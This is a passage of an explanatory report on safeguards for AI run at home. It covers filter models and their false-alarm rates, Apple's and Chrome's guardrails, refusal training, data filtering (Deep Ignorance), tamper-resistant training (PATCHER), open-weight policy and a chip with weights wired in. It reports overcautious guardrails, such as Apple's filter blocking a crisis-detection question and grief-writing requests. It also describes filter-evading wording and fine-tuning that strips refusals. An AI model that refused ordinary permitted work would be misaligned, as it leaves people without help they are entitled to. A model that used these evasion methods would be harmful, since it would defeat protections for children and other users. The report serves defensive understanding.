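OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 20b version had an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation test from 2022 and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. The 120b version, which needs more memory, did no better on these tests, scoring 82.9% and 79.3%.

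In a harder test, OpenAI gave the filter several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every label was right. The 20b version scored 43.6% and the 120b version 46.3%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. A filter that judged each of five policies correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Still, OpenAI's guide reports that each added policy lowers accuracy somewhat, which is a reason to keep a household's policies few.

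Models make more mistakes when the rules are complicated. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tested models on 1,000 conversations with written policies. For each conversation, a model had to name every rule the conversation broke and no others. With about 16 independent rules per policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was right in 36.8% of cases. When the researchers added exceptions and conditions, bringing the average to about 29 rules, it was right in 2.3%. GPT-5.5, a far larger cloud model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%.

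Much of the difficulty came from working through the whole policy at once. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and arranged the relevant parts of the policy around it, the 20b version got 28.4% of the cases with exceptions right. A parent's policy with two or three rules is much easier than any of these policies, but this filter is still likely to misapply a rule like "no violent stories, except for school, unless it is after eight o'clock".

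There is less independent evidence on other languages, and it is less encouraging. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rules from national and regional AI policies to build a test in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Korean and Turkish. They wrote direct requests that broke a rule, then disguised them as professional or bureaucratic enquiries. The test also included answers that broke a rule in subtle ways.

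| Filter | Direct requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Unsafe answers caught | Harmless direct requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% | 72% | 44% | 27% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 8B (2025) | 59% | 14% | 9% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 40% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 16% | 3% | 4% |

The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because Zhao and colleagues gave it the rule being tested, while the fixed filters had only their own categories. Many of the rules also cover subjects that general filters were not trained on. Zhao and colleagues were also promoting a rival filter, which came first on most measures. On six older multilingual tests of more familiar harms, Nvidia's filter had an average F1 of 0.76, ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard at 0.71 and the 4-billion-weight Qwen3Guard at 0.69. So an owner-written policy helps most when the rules are unusual, and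 a fixed filter can do as well or better on ordinary harms.

Small filters did fairly well on those older tests. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 0.67, only two points below the version with 8 billion.

Filters do worse in languages with little training text. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen's filter agreed with human judges on all 50 Korean examples but on only 35 of 50 in Swahili. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, gives gpt-oss-safeguard a score of 97.26 in English but warns that such scores do not carry over to low-resource languages.

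Developers are working on filters that cover more languages. *CREST* (2025) presents a filter with 0.5 billion weights for more than 100 languages, trained on data from 13. OpenAI's report gives results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but they measure how well the model answers exam questions rather than how well it filters text. A family that speaks Swahili at home should test a filter on its own messages before trusting it.

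### Why most alarms at home are false

A filter can classify nearly every message correctly and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a household sends 200 messages a day and 1 in 500 breaks the parent's policy. The filter catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other messages. These assumed numbers are deliberately favorable to the filter.

Breaches per day: 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4

True alarms per day: 0.4 × 95% = 0.38

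False alarms per day: 199.6 × 2% = 3.99

Share of alarms that are right: 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 3.99) = 8.7%

The parent gets about four alarms a day, and roughly 9% are correct. Harmless messages outnumber breaches by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless messages produces more alarms than all the breaches do.

Catching more breaches would barely change this. Even if the filter caught every breach, only 9.1% of its alarms would be right. Reducing false alarms would help much more, as the table shows for the same household.

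| Breaches caught | Harmless messages flagged | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 27% | 54 | 0.7% |
| 95% | 2% | 4.0 | 8.7% |
| 98% | 1% | 2.0 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 0.4 | 49% |

The first row uses gpt-oss-safeguard's results on direct requests in BabelSafe. That test is harsher than home use because its harmless requests deliberately mention harmful things. The third row uses limits from *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which reports that a company's filter in daily operation blocks under 1% of harmless requests and lets through under 2% of bad ones. The filter's operators maintain it continuously, which a parent is unlikely to do. In Nvidia's tests, its 2026 filter wrongly flagged 0.1%, 3% and 6% of the items in three sets of harmless images and questions, so 2% is a reasonable guess for a good filter on ordinary material.

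Published F1 scores don't reveal this problem because test sets contain a much larger share of unsafe texts than a home does. The filter in the example would have an F1 of 96% on a test in which half the texts are unsafe, but with the same error rates it has an F1 of 16% in the household. A parent who reads "96%" on a download page may then find that eleven of the first twelve alarms are false, even if the filter is installed correctly.

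The filter misses only one breach every 50 days in this example, so false alarms are the bigger problem. If the software sends the parent each flagged message, she reads about 30 a week to find two or three real breaches, and she sees a good deal of her child's private, harmless conversation. After a month she may stop looking, as an owner might with NemoClaw's approval requests. If the software blocks flagged answers automatically, the child loses about four harmless answers a day and may start looking for another chatbot. Automatic blocking makes sense for the few topics where one miss would be serious, and a weekly summary is probably enough for the rest.

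A small clinic with the same number of messages would probably see more false alarms, because its ordinary messages resemble what filters look for. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a nurse asking about overdose thresholds. They also found that filters reacted to "coke" as a drink and "shoot" in photography, and a clinic uses many more such words. Blocking could delay an answer that a nurse needs urgently, so the clinic would do better to write a policy that lists dosage questions as safe and have someone review the alarms at the end of the day. For this, gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral would suit the clinic better than a filter with fixed categories.

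A second check can also cut false alarms. OpenAI uses one on its own servers, where small, fast filters pick out messages on sensitive subjects and a slower reasoning model reviews them. If the household added a second filter with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, false alarms would fall to 0.08 a day and 82% of alarms would be correct. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same words, so the improvement would be smaller, but it could still be worth the memory the second filter uses.

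### Apple's built-in model

Apple's operating systems include a language model that runs on the device. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (Apple, 2025) places it at the core of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. App developers can use it through the Foundation Models framework, so an app can, for example, summarise a diary entry without a cloud service or a model of its own.

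*Safety and Best Practices*, an independent guide for developers, describes three layers of protection in iOS 26, the iPhone software released in autumn 2025. A filter checks the developer's instructions, the user's request and any calls to outside tools before they reach the model. The model itself has safety training. A second filter checks the answer before the app receives it. If either filter blocks the text, the app gets an error instead of an answer. The guide suggests that developers test whether the guardrails block instructions for self-harm and hateful content, as they should.

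Apple lets developers relax these checks with a permissive setting for apps that mainly rework the user's text, for instance by summarising or rephrasing it. Sensitive material in that text then no longer triggers an error by itself, although the model may still decline the request. The setting applies only to plain-text answers. According to the guide, no setting turns the protections off completely.

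Developers have complained that the guardrails block too much. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum, one wrote that the guardrails had broken every practical use he or she had tried. According to the guide, Apple had relaxed them somewhat by the time iOS 26 came out. Its author also worked on an app for people writing about trauma and grief, where at first only about 60% of appropriate requests got through. Better examples in the prompts and the permissive setting raised that to nearly 100%.

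The most troubling complaint comes from the developer of an app that helps people cut down on social media. Many of its users have mental health difficulties, so the app asks Apple's model whether a user seems to be in deep distress and, if so, shows crisis resources. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the developer reports that the guardrails often block that question, so a false alarm from one safeguard stops another from showing the person help.

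These are individual complaints and do not show how often the filter is wrong, but Apple appears to take them seriously. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, the person who wrote Apple's safety article says the company is working on false refusals and asks developers to send examples.

Apple's filter stays in place because it is part of the operating system, whose files apps cannot change. Apple signs the operating system cryptographically, and an iPhone checks the signature when it starts up, a process called secure boot, and will not run an altered copy. An iPhone owner who finds the filter too strict, or too lax for a child, has to wait for Apple to change it, whereas a parent who writes a bad policy on a home AI box can correct it the same evening.

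Apple enforces its text filter only on its own model. The developer who complained during the iOS 26 tests mentioned that each app could instead ship with a copy of Mistral or Qwen, but objected mainly that this would waste space and power. Apple's filter doesn't check conversations in such an app, which has only the filter its developer added, if any. Apple can still refuse to carry the app in its store.

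### Chrome and the limits of a filter on an open computer

Google can add a small language model, Gemini Nano, to its Chrome browser on desktop computers, where Google controls the browser but not the operating system. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, written for engineers on the open-source project behind Chrome, says that users can see a model's weights and output, and that preventing this is not feasible on the devices where Chrome runs.

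Someone who can read the weights can copy them and run them in other software, without the browser's filters. Chromium still advises engineers to filter output where possible and to let people report bad results. This is sensible because most people use a browser as it comes and so benefit from its filters. Chrome can also verify that a model came through its own update system, which protects users from models that outsiders have tampered with.

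The guidelines also warn that if an attacker controls any of the text that goes into a model, engineers should assume that the attacker controls everything that comes out. This applies to every filter model, because a filter's label is also a model's output, and whoever writes the text being checked may be able to influence it. When Zhao and colleagues added wording designed to mislead filters to their disguised requests, the share that gpt-oss-safeguard caught fell from 72% to 43%. For an agent that reads strangers' email, a filter is therefore a useful addition to NemoClaw's fixed checks on folders and addresses, but a poor replacement for them.

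### Who can switch the filter off

On a home AI box, a filter model is an ordinary program. A child or a clinic's employee with a limited account cannot stop it or edit its policy if the filtered chat software is the only way that account can reach the main model. The filter also works for an owner who wants it, perhaps to keep an agent from sending something embarrassing.

An owner can close the filter, delete it or write a policy that permits everything, and the main model will keep answering as before. Apple's filter is harder to remove, but an owner can avoid it by using a different model on a different computer. In both cases, the only remaining guardrails are the refusals that the developer trained into the main model's weights.

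## Safeguards trained into models that anyone can download

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests even without a filter. But an owner who has the weights can train the model further, which may undo the developer's training.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a language model in two main stages. The first, *pre-training*, takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and picks up nearly all its knowledge this way. At the end it can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. If someone types a question about poisons, it may answer, add four more questions, or write a page of a detective novel, because each is a plausible continuation.

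*Post-training* turns this into an assistant. Part of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, here requests paired with good answers. When the request is harmful, the good answer is a refusal. Developers also use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which the model writes several answers, people say which they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. If people keep preferring a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse, usually even for poisons that never came up in training.

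Developers train their models to refuse different requests. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes an informal test from May 2025 that put the same requests to cloud models and to open-weight models running on a MacBook with 128 GB of memory. The cloud models refused to write false information about elections, except for Mistral's, which wrote it about American elections but not French ones. The models on the MacBook generally complied, some with a warning. Most of them refused a request about violent revolution. The exception, a copy of a Qwen model modified to remove its refusals, gave instructions for attacks.

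### Why refusals are thin protection on a home box

Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers, finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge of poisons, for example, largely intact and changes only how the model responds when someone asks about them.

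Owners can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data has weakened models' safety training. A small clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own letters to match its house style should check afterwards that the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

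Most owners don't know how to remove a safeguard and don't want to, but one capable person can remove it and publish the altered copy for everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A safeguard in the weights therefore has to withstand the most capable person who wants to remove it.

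Trained refusals are still useful at home. A child with a limited account cannot replace the model, and if the owner doesn't change the weights, the model will usually refuse to help a fourteen-year-old plan a starvation diet.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous text out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a different approach, which was to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model, the baseline, got all of the text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their full procedure has two steps:

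1. A program searches every document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in. About 92% of documents pass at this point.
2. A small classifier reads the rest. The researchers trained it partly on examples that experts had labelled, so that it could tell a paper on modifying a virus from a general biology text. Documents that score above a threshold come out.

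Together, the two steps took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. But for the first 500 billion tokens, the team cautiously used only the blocklist, which removed about one document in twelve. It could easily have removed a hospital newsletter that mentioned pathogens and toxins. For some models, the team used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens to let harmless documents back in.

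The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. It is easy to beat chance on such tests without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. The team therefore threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also added a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

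The researchers next tested *tamper resistance*, the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model one has a copy of. They tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with about 300 million tokens of scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps (a step is one small update to the weights). The models largely resisted all of this training, which was more than ten times as much as the safeguards added to finished models could withstand.

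The strongest of those added safeguards was *circuit breaking*. It trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous material. The two approaches have different weak points:

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Much less knowledge than the baseline | Much less knowledge than the baseline |
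| Further training on the missing biology | Largely resisted for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Further training on unrelated text | No change | Protection soon lost |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model used it | Model mostly could not use it |
| Further training and a supplied answer together | Failed | Failed |

The third row matters to owners who mean no harm. The clinic that trains a model on its house style could gradually disable circuit breaking without noticing, but the same training would not restore the knowledge left out of a filtered model.

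Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities. They did about as well as the baseline on an exam covering 53 subjects outside the filtered area, and on tests of common sense and reading. But the models were weak. The team stopped training once the baseline got half of the original biology questions right, and never turned the models into chat assistants. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much heavier filtering. The models that people run on a 128 GB home box can be more than fifteen times as large as the ones tested.

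Three hundred million tokens is also only about 0.055% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, and the further training took around 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who gets that far could easily continue. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining suitable text, because the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make and a truly dangerous dataset would need experts willing to write it. Nobody has measured how large this obstacle is, but it would probably stop a hobbyist with a home box and not a government laboratory.

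### When someone supplies the missing information

The main weakness of a filtered model is that it can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary, even though they had not learned the biology in training.

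This gap is serious on a home box because many owners run agents, and an agent with a search tool keeps adding documents to its prompt. NemoClaw's rules could block the agent from particular sites, but the owner writes those rules.

How much harm this allows is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could just read it, in which case the model adds little. But finding the right paper takes skill. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better than amateurs do, and suggest the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a poor research assistant for someone planning an attack, even with a search tool. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

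*Deep Ignorance* also reports an attempt to teach the models false biology, on the theory that wrong knowledge would be harder to correct than no knowledge. The attempt failed, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

If a developer trains a model that plays chess well to decline all games, the weights still contain everything it needs to choose good moves, so further training only has to undo the refusal. Teaching chess to a model that has never seen a game takes more work, because someone has to find games to train it on and the model has to learn the rules, the openings and the endings.

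O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and others, which described fine-tuning as learning a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. This explains why so many safeguards can be removed quickly. Tse and colleagues conclude that nobody can reactivate an ability the model never had.

The argument applies better to facts than to behaviour. Other researchers have filtered insulting and hateful text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much a model has to know. Details of a laboratory technique appear in few documents, and a model that never sees those documents lacks the details. Being cruel takes no special knowledge, and a model may even need to have seen cruelty to recognise and avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so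 far.

Filtering therefore does little to prevent most of what parents worry about. A model can write a sexual or frightening story using ordinary words, so families still depend on refusal training and a filter model that reads the text.

Even for science, filtering has a mixed record. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works when a developer removes a whole field, but that it has failed for narrower scientific topics. They also cite a 2025 OpenAI study in which filtering was ineffective for the company's gpt-oss models. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell whether the method doesn't work or was applied poorly.

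### When the dangerous skill is also the useful one

Few owners would miss the details of modifying viruses, but many would miss help with programming, because writing and repairing code is one of the main reasons people buy these machines.

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that can repair software but cannot break into it. To fix a flaw that lets strangers read a customer database, the model has to identify the flaw, work out what an attacker could do with it, and check that the attack no longer works after the repair. An intruder needs almost all the same knowledge. If the developer removes every text about security flaws from the training data, the model gets worse at both repairing software and breaking into it, and the owner's code becomes less safe.

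Filtering training data may not stop a model from learning to hack, because a model that has read a lot of ordinary code may be able to work out for itself where programs fail. Casper and colleagues say it is still an unsolved problem to predict which abilities will emerge from harmless-looking data. They also leave open whether filtering can limit hacking without damaging defence.

A developer could instead train the risky skill into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the public version. Tse and colleagues cite a July 2026 study from Anthropic that did this, though only at small scale. The developer would not have to train two models, but the programmer would still get the version that is bad at security.

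### How well the newer defences hold

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer and sort the available methods into five groups. The last column of the table shows how each group applies to a home box that stays offline.

| Method | What the developer does | What remains on the box |
|---|---|---|
| Curating training data | Leaves dangerous material out | The gap in knowledge, until someone fills it |
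| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that later changes do less damage | Some protection against further training |
| Tampering tests | Tries to make the model dangerous before release | Nothing directly, but the results can stop a release |
| Staged release | Gives access to small groups first | Nothing, once the weights are public |
| Tracing | Marks the weights so that people can recognise copies | A mark, which matters only if someone shares the model |

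Tamper-resistant training has a poor record under outside testing. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also needs outside confirmation, because the team ran the attacks on its own models.

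Tse and colleagues reach a similar judgement. Their framework comes from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in openness. They nevertheless write that a little further training can often undo current methods for making models refuse requests or forget knowledge. Methods for forgetting tend to hide the knowledge without deleting it, and developers' tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If that holds, a home box with enough memory to run a larger model needs better safeguards to remain as safe as a smaller one.

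The most promising recent numbers come from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which presents a method called PATCHER. During training the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker, lets the simulated attacker retrain a copy of the model for many steps, and records the total change in the weights. The developer then trains the real model to give safe answers even with that change added. If θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the recorded change, the training tries to minimise

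α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L measures how far the model is from giving the safe answers, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attacked version gets. Say L is 0.2 for the model as it stands and 3.0 after the attack. With α at 0.5 the total is 1.6, nearly all of it from the attacked version, so that is where training makes the most difference. Earlier methods simulated a new attack for every update, which was so expensive that the attacks had to be short. PATCHER reuses each recorded change for many updates and can therefore afford longer ones.

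The researchers attacked the finished models by training them on three sets of harmful data, then counted how many harmful requests each model answered. The table compares ordinary safety training (first figure) with PATCHER (second figure) on three benchmarks.

| Harmful data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 56% → 18% | 39% → 18% | 59% → 27% |
| Second set | 70% → 37% | 30% → 19% | 67% → 48% |
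| Third set | 76% → 71% | 25% → 16% | 71% → 57% |

The paper's summary gives reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% against the next-best method. Those figures match the first row, where PATCHER did best and the next-best method was ordinary safety training. In the third row, the reduction on AdvBench is only 6%. TAR, an earlier defence with the same purpose, did worse than ordinary safety training in every column. PATCHER is therefore a real improvement over weak alternatives, but an attacker would still get answers to between a sixth and nearly three quarters of harmful requests. The main tests also used a model with 1.5 billion weights, which is very small for a home box.

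Few of these methods had reached the models that people download. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, though developers may do more than they document. Only OpenAI had published tampering tests, for gpt-oss, and it reported that even versions retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. That result is reassuring about gpt-oss but is little evidence about the stronger models released since.

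### Rules written for data centres

If training cannot keep an owner within the developer's limits, the law might be able to. Sokhansanj argues that current AI law is badly suited to this because lawmakers assumed that models would run in data centres, where an identifiable company can label what the model produces and answer to a regulator. China and the EU require labels on AI-generated content, for example, but a model running on a personal device may not add them, and no official will see that they are missing. Licences are also hard to enforce on such devices. A developer can forbid fraud in its terms of use, but the usual penalty is to cut off access, which doesn't work on a person who already has the weights.

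Size thresholds also miss many home models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so puts stricter duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. For a model with 27 billion weights and an assumed 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

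That is a quarter of the threshold. Retraining such a model to remove its safeguards takes far less computation still, so the change that matters most for safety falls below the threshold.

Sokhansanj opposes state inspection of personal computers because it would be impractical and would violate people's rights. The main technical proposal is an *ethical runtime environment*, a layer of software around the model in which the owner sets the limits. A therapist could block answers that might hurt vulnerable patients, and a parent could set rules for a child. The software could also check that nobody has tampered with the model, but owners could change or disable any of these safeguards.

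NemoClaw and gpt-oss-safeguard already do parts of this job, and they have the same limit: they protect only owners who want them.

The other proposals depend on cooperation too. Sokhansanj proposes that communities of developers agree on voluntary labels for AI-generated content and watch public projects for signs of danger. Many bodies, from national regulators to professional associations, would share authority, an arrangement the political scientist Elinor Ostrom called *polycentric* governance. A legal *safe harbour*, which would protect people from some liability if they use the agreed safeguards, is the idea most likely to persuade a reluctant owner. A small business might well turn on labels to get that protection, but a criminal who expects never to be identified has no use for protection from lawsuits.

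### Whether to restrict open weights

The alternative is to act before the weights are public. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act if necessary. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which recounts that decision, lists Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as supporters of open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that want the most advanced models kept closed. Commercial interest explains some of this, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models and Nvidia sells the machines that run them. The NTIA's conclusion is now two years old, and open-weight models have since come to within months of the best closed ones.

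Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open weights could make things less safe. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so open weights are their main way to get AI they control. If open weights disappear and nothing replaces them, people will get models through informal channels or from providers beyond the reach of the law, and the authorities will see less than before. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools.

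Both examples show people getting around a ban, but they don't show that the ban made matters worse overall, since it may still have reduced the number of chips that reached buyers. The argument is strongest for models that are already public, where a restriction would mostly burden people who obey it. It is weaker for unreleased models, because outsiders cannot share weights that only the developer has.

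Gomes would keep weights open and move the controls into hardware, using chips that can prove to an outside authority what they have been used for. Existing chips, including those in every home AI box sold so far, would keep running without such controls for years.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that a developer should publish a model's weights only after credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Meanwhile, governments should pay for better safeguards and prepare the public and its institutions. They warn against waiting for proof of harm, because by then the weights will be widely distributed. They acknowledge that if one company withholds a model it considers too dangerous, another can publish an equally capable one after hardly any testing. Careful developers would then lose customers, and the risk would remain.

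This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the safety of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest" between countries. It also says that some models might enable serious misuse if their weights are released, even with safeguards. Regulators can judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. This test is sensible for a single model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

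Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, should release a yellow one in stages or to selected users, and should hold back a red one. The developer has to judge the zone by what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Z.AI followed a staged plan with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of the model's dual-use abilities. Security firms tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI published the weights last. A delay like this gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before everyone has a model that can find them, but it does not change what an owner can do with the weights afterwards.

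Delaying a release and building better safeguards both cost the developer money, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so companies have little incentive to develop strong protections for open-weight models, as Casper and colleagues find. If governments want that work done before the weights are public, they will probably have to require it or pay for it.

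## A chip with the model wired into it

Owners can retrain an open-weight model because its weights are stored on a drive, in a file that anyone with administrator rights can replace. In February 2026 the Toronto start-up Taalas unveiled the HC1, a chip with the weights built into its circuits. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta published in July 2024, and further training cannot alter the copy in the chip. A home AI box built around such a chip might therefore keep the refusals that the model's developer trained into it, even if the owner wanted to remove them. Taalas designed the chip for speed, so its use as a safeguard is an inference from how it works.

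### How the HC1 works

A factory prints a chip in layers, using a stencil called a mask for each one. In *mask ROM* (read-only memory), the printed pattern is the data. A wire in one place might stand for a 1 and a gap for a 0, and software can't change the pattern once the layer is finished. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the HC1 keeps the model's weights in mask ROM. Taalas's co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told the site that a single transistor can store four bits of a weight and do the multiplication that uses them, but the company has kept the details secret.

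The chip also has SRAM, a fast kind of memory that software can rewrite. It holds any adapters and the cache of the conversation so far. Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that customers can fine-tune the chip's Llama with adapters and choose how much text it can take into account at once.

At an average of 4 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 4 GB, all of which an ordinary computer has to read from memory for every token. To reach 17,000 tokens per second, the speed Taalas reports for one user, ordinary memory would have to deliver

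4 GB × 17,000 = 68,000 GB per second

That is about 250 times the bandwidth of a DGX Spark, which could produce at most 68 tokens per second with the same model. The HC1 avoids this traffic because each weight is already where the chip uses it. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* gives speeds for the same model on other data-centre hardware:

| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
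|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | Nvidia |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | Taalas |

heise online got nearly 16,000 tokens per second from Taalas's public chatbot, so the claim about speed holds up. The comparison is less fair to graphics processors in a data centre, where they serve many people at once. In a home with one or two users, the speed for each user matters more.

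An HC1 card draws about 200 watts. Bajic says the technology uses a tenth of the power of existing hardware and costs a twentieth as much to build, but Taalas gave no price at the launch.

The HC1 stores some weights in 3 bits and others in 6. Three bits can represent only 8 values and six bits 64, so Taalas had to round the original weights harshly. Bajic concedes that this makes the model somewhat worse than the same model on a graphics processor, but he doesn't say by how much. He promises standard 4-bit weights in the next generation. The rounding could also affect which requests the model refuses, so a vendor would need to test the model as it runs on the chip.

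Taalas changes two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers to wire in a different model, according to the blog post *AI baked into silicon*. Taalas says it can go from receiving a model to working hardware in two months. The HC1 is weak evidence for that claim, because its model was 19 months old at launch. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, Willison (2026) suspected a long lead time. Bajic says Taalas picked this older Llama because it was small and freely available. The company also had to design the rest of the chip, work it would not have to repeat for the next model.

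### AMD's purchase and the chances of a home version

AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas, and completed the purchase on 17 November. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional.

AMD now owns both a home AI box, the Ryzen AI Halo, and a way to wire a model into a chip, but its August announcement mentions no consumer device. AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct graphics processors for data centres. Taalas had been aiming at data centres too. In February, heise online reported that Taalas was not concerned with AI that runs on devices without a cloud connection.

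A 200-watt card with a standard PCI Express connection could fit in a desktop PC. Fitting a large model is harder. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and Taalas expects a next-generation chip to hold 20 billion. A model with 120 billion weights would need 15 HC1 cards, drawing 3,000 watts in total, or six of the newer chips. Most households would therefore be limited to a small model.

On the other hand, a wired chip needs no separate memory for its weights, and memory is why home AI boxes are so expensive in 2026. A vendor could sell a fairly cheap box that answers very quickly and has too little memory to run a large downloaded model.

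### What the owner could not change

Suppose a vendor sells such a box to families, with a model that refuses to help with fraud. Neither the owner nor an outsider can fine-tune the base weights or overwrite them with an altered copy. Keeping outsiders out helps even an owner who has no interest in fraud. An attacker using the NemoClaw flaw that exposed an agent's model to tampering could not have changed the base weights of a wired chip.

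*AI baked into silicon* also compares these chips with open-weight models. In both cases, no company sees how people use the model or can cut off their access. But people can copy a file of weights millions of times, whereas anyone who wants to misuse a chip has to get hold of one. The post reports no experiments, and Taalas's launch announcement does not discuss safety, so the case for a wired-in safeguard rests on reasoning about how the chip works.

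A hard-to-copy chip gives no protection if the model is Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta has already published the weights. An owner who dislikes the chip's refusals can download the same model and retrain that copy. A compressed version runs, very slowly, even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card.

Wiring a model into a chip would add more protection if the developer has never published the model's weights. The Next Platform speculates that OpenAI and Anthropic might order chips for their own models. A buyer would then have a strong model at home without receiving a file of weights to retrain. A well-equipped laboratory might still be able to read the weights from the chip's layers, but most owners could not.

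A model trained without dangerous material, like the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, would also suit a wired chip. The owner could not restore the missing knowledge by retraining the base weights, but could still put a document containing it into the prompt.

### Why adapters matter so much

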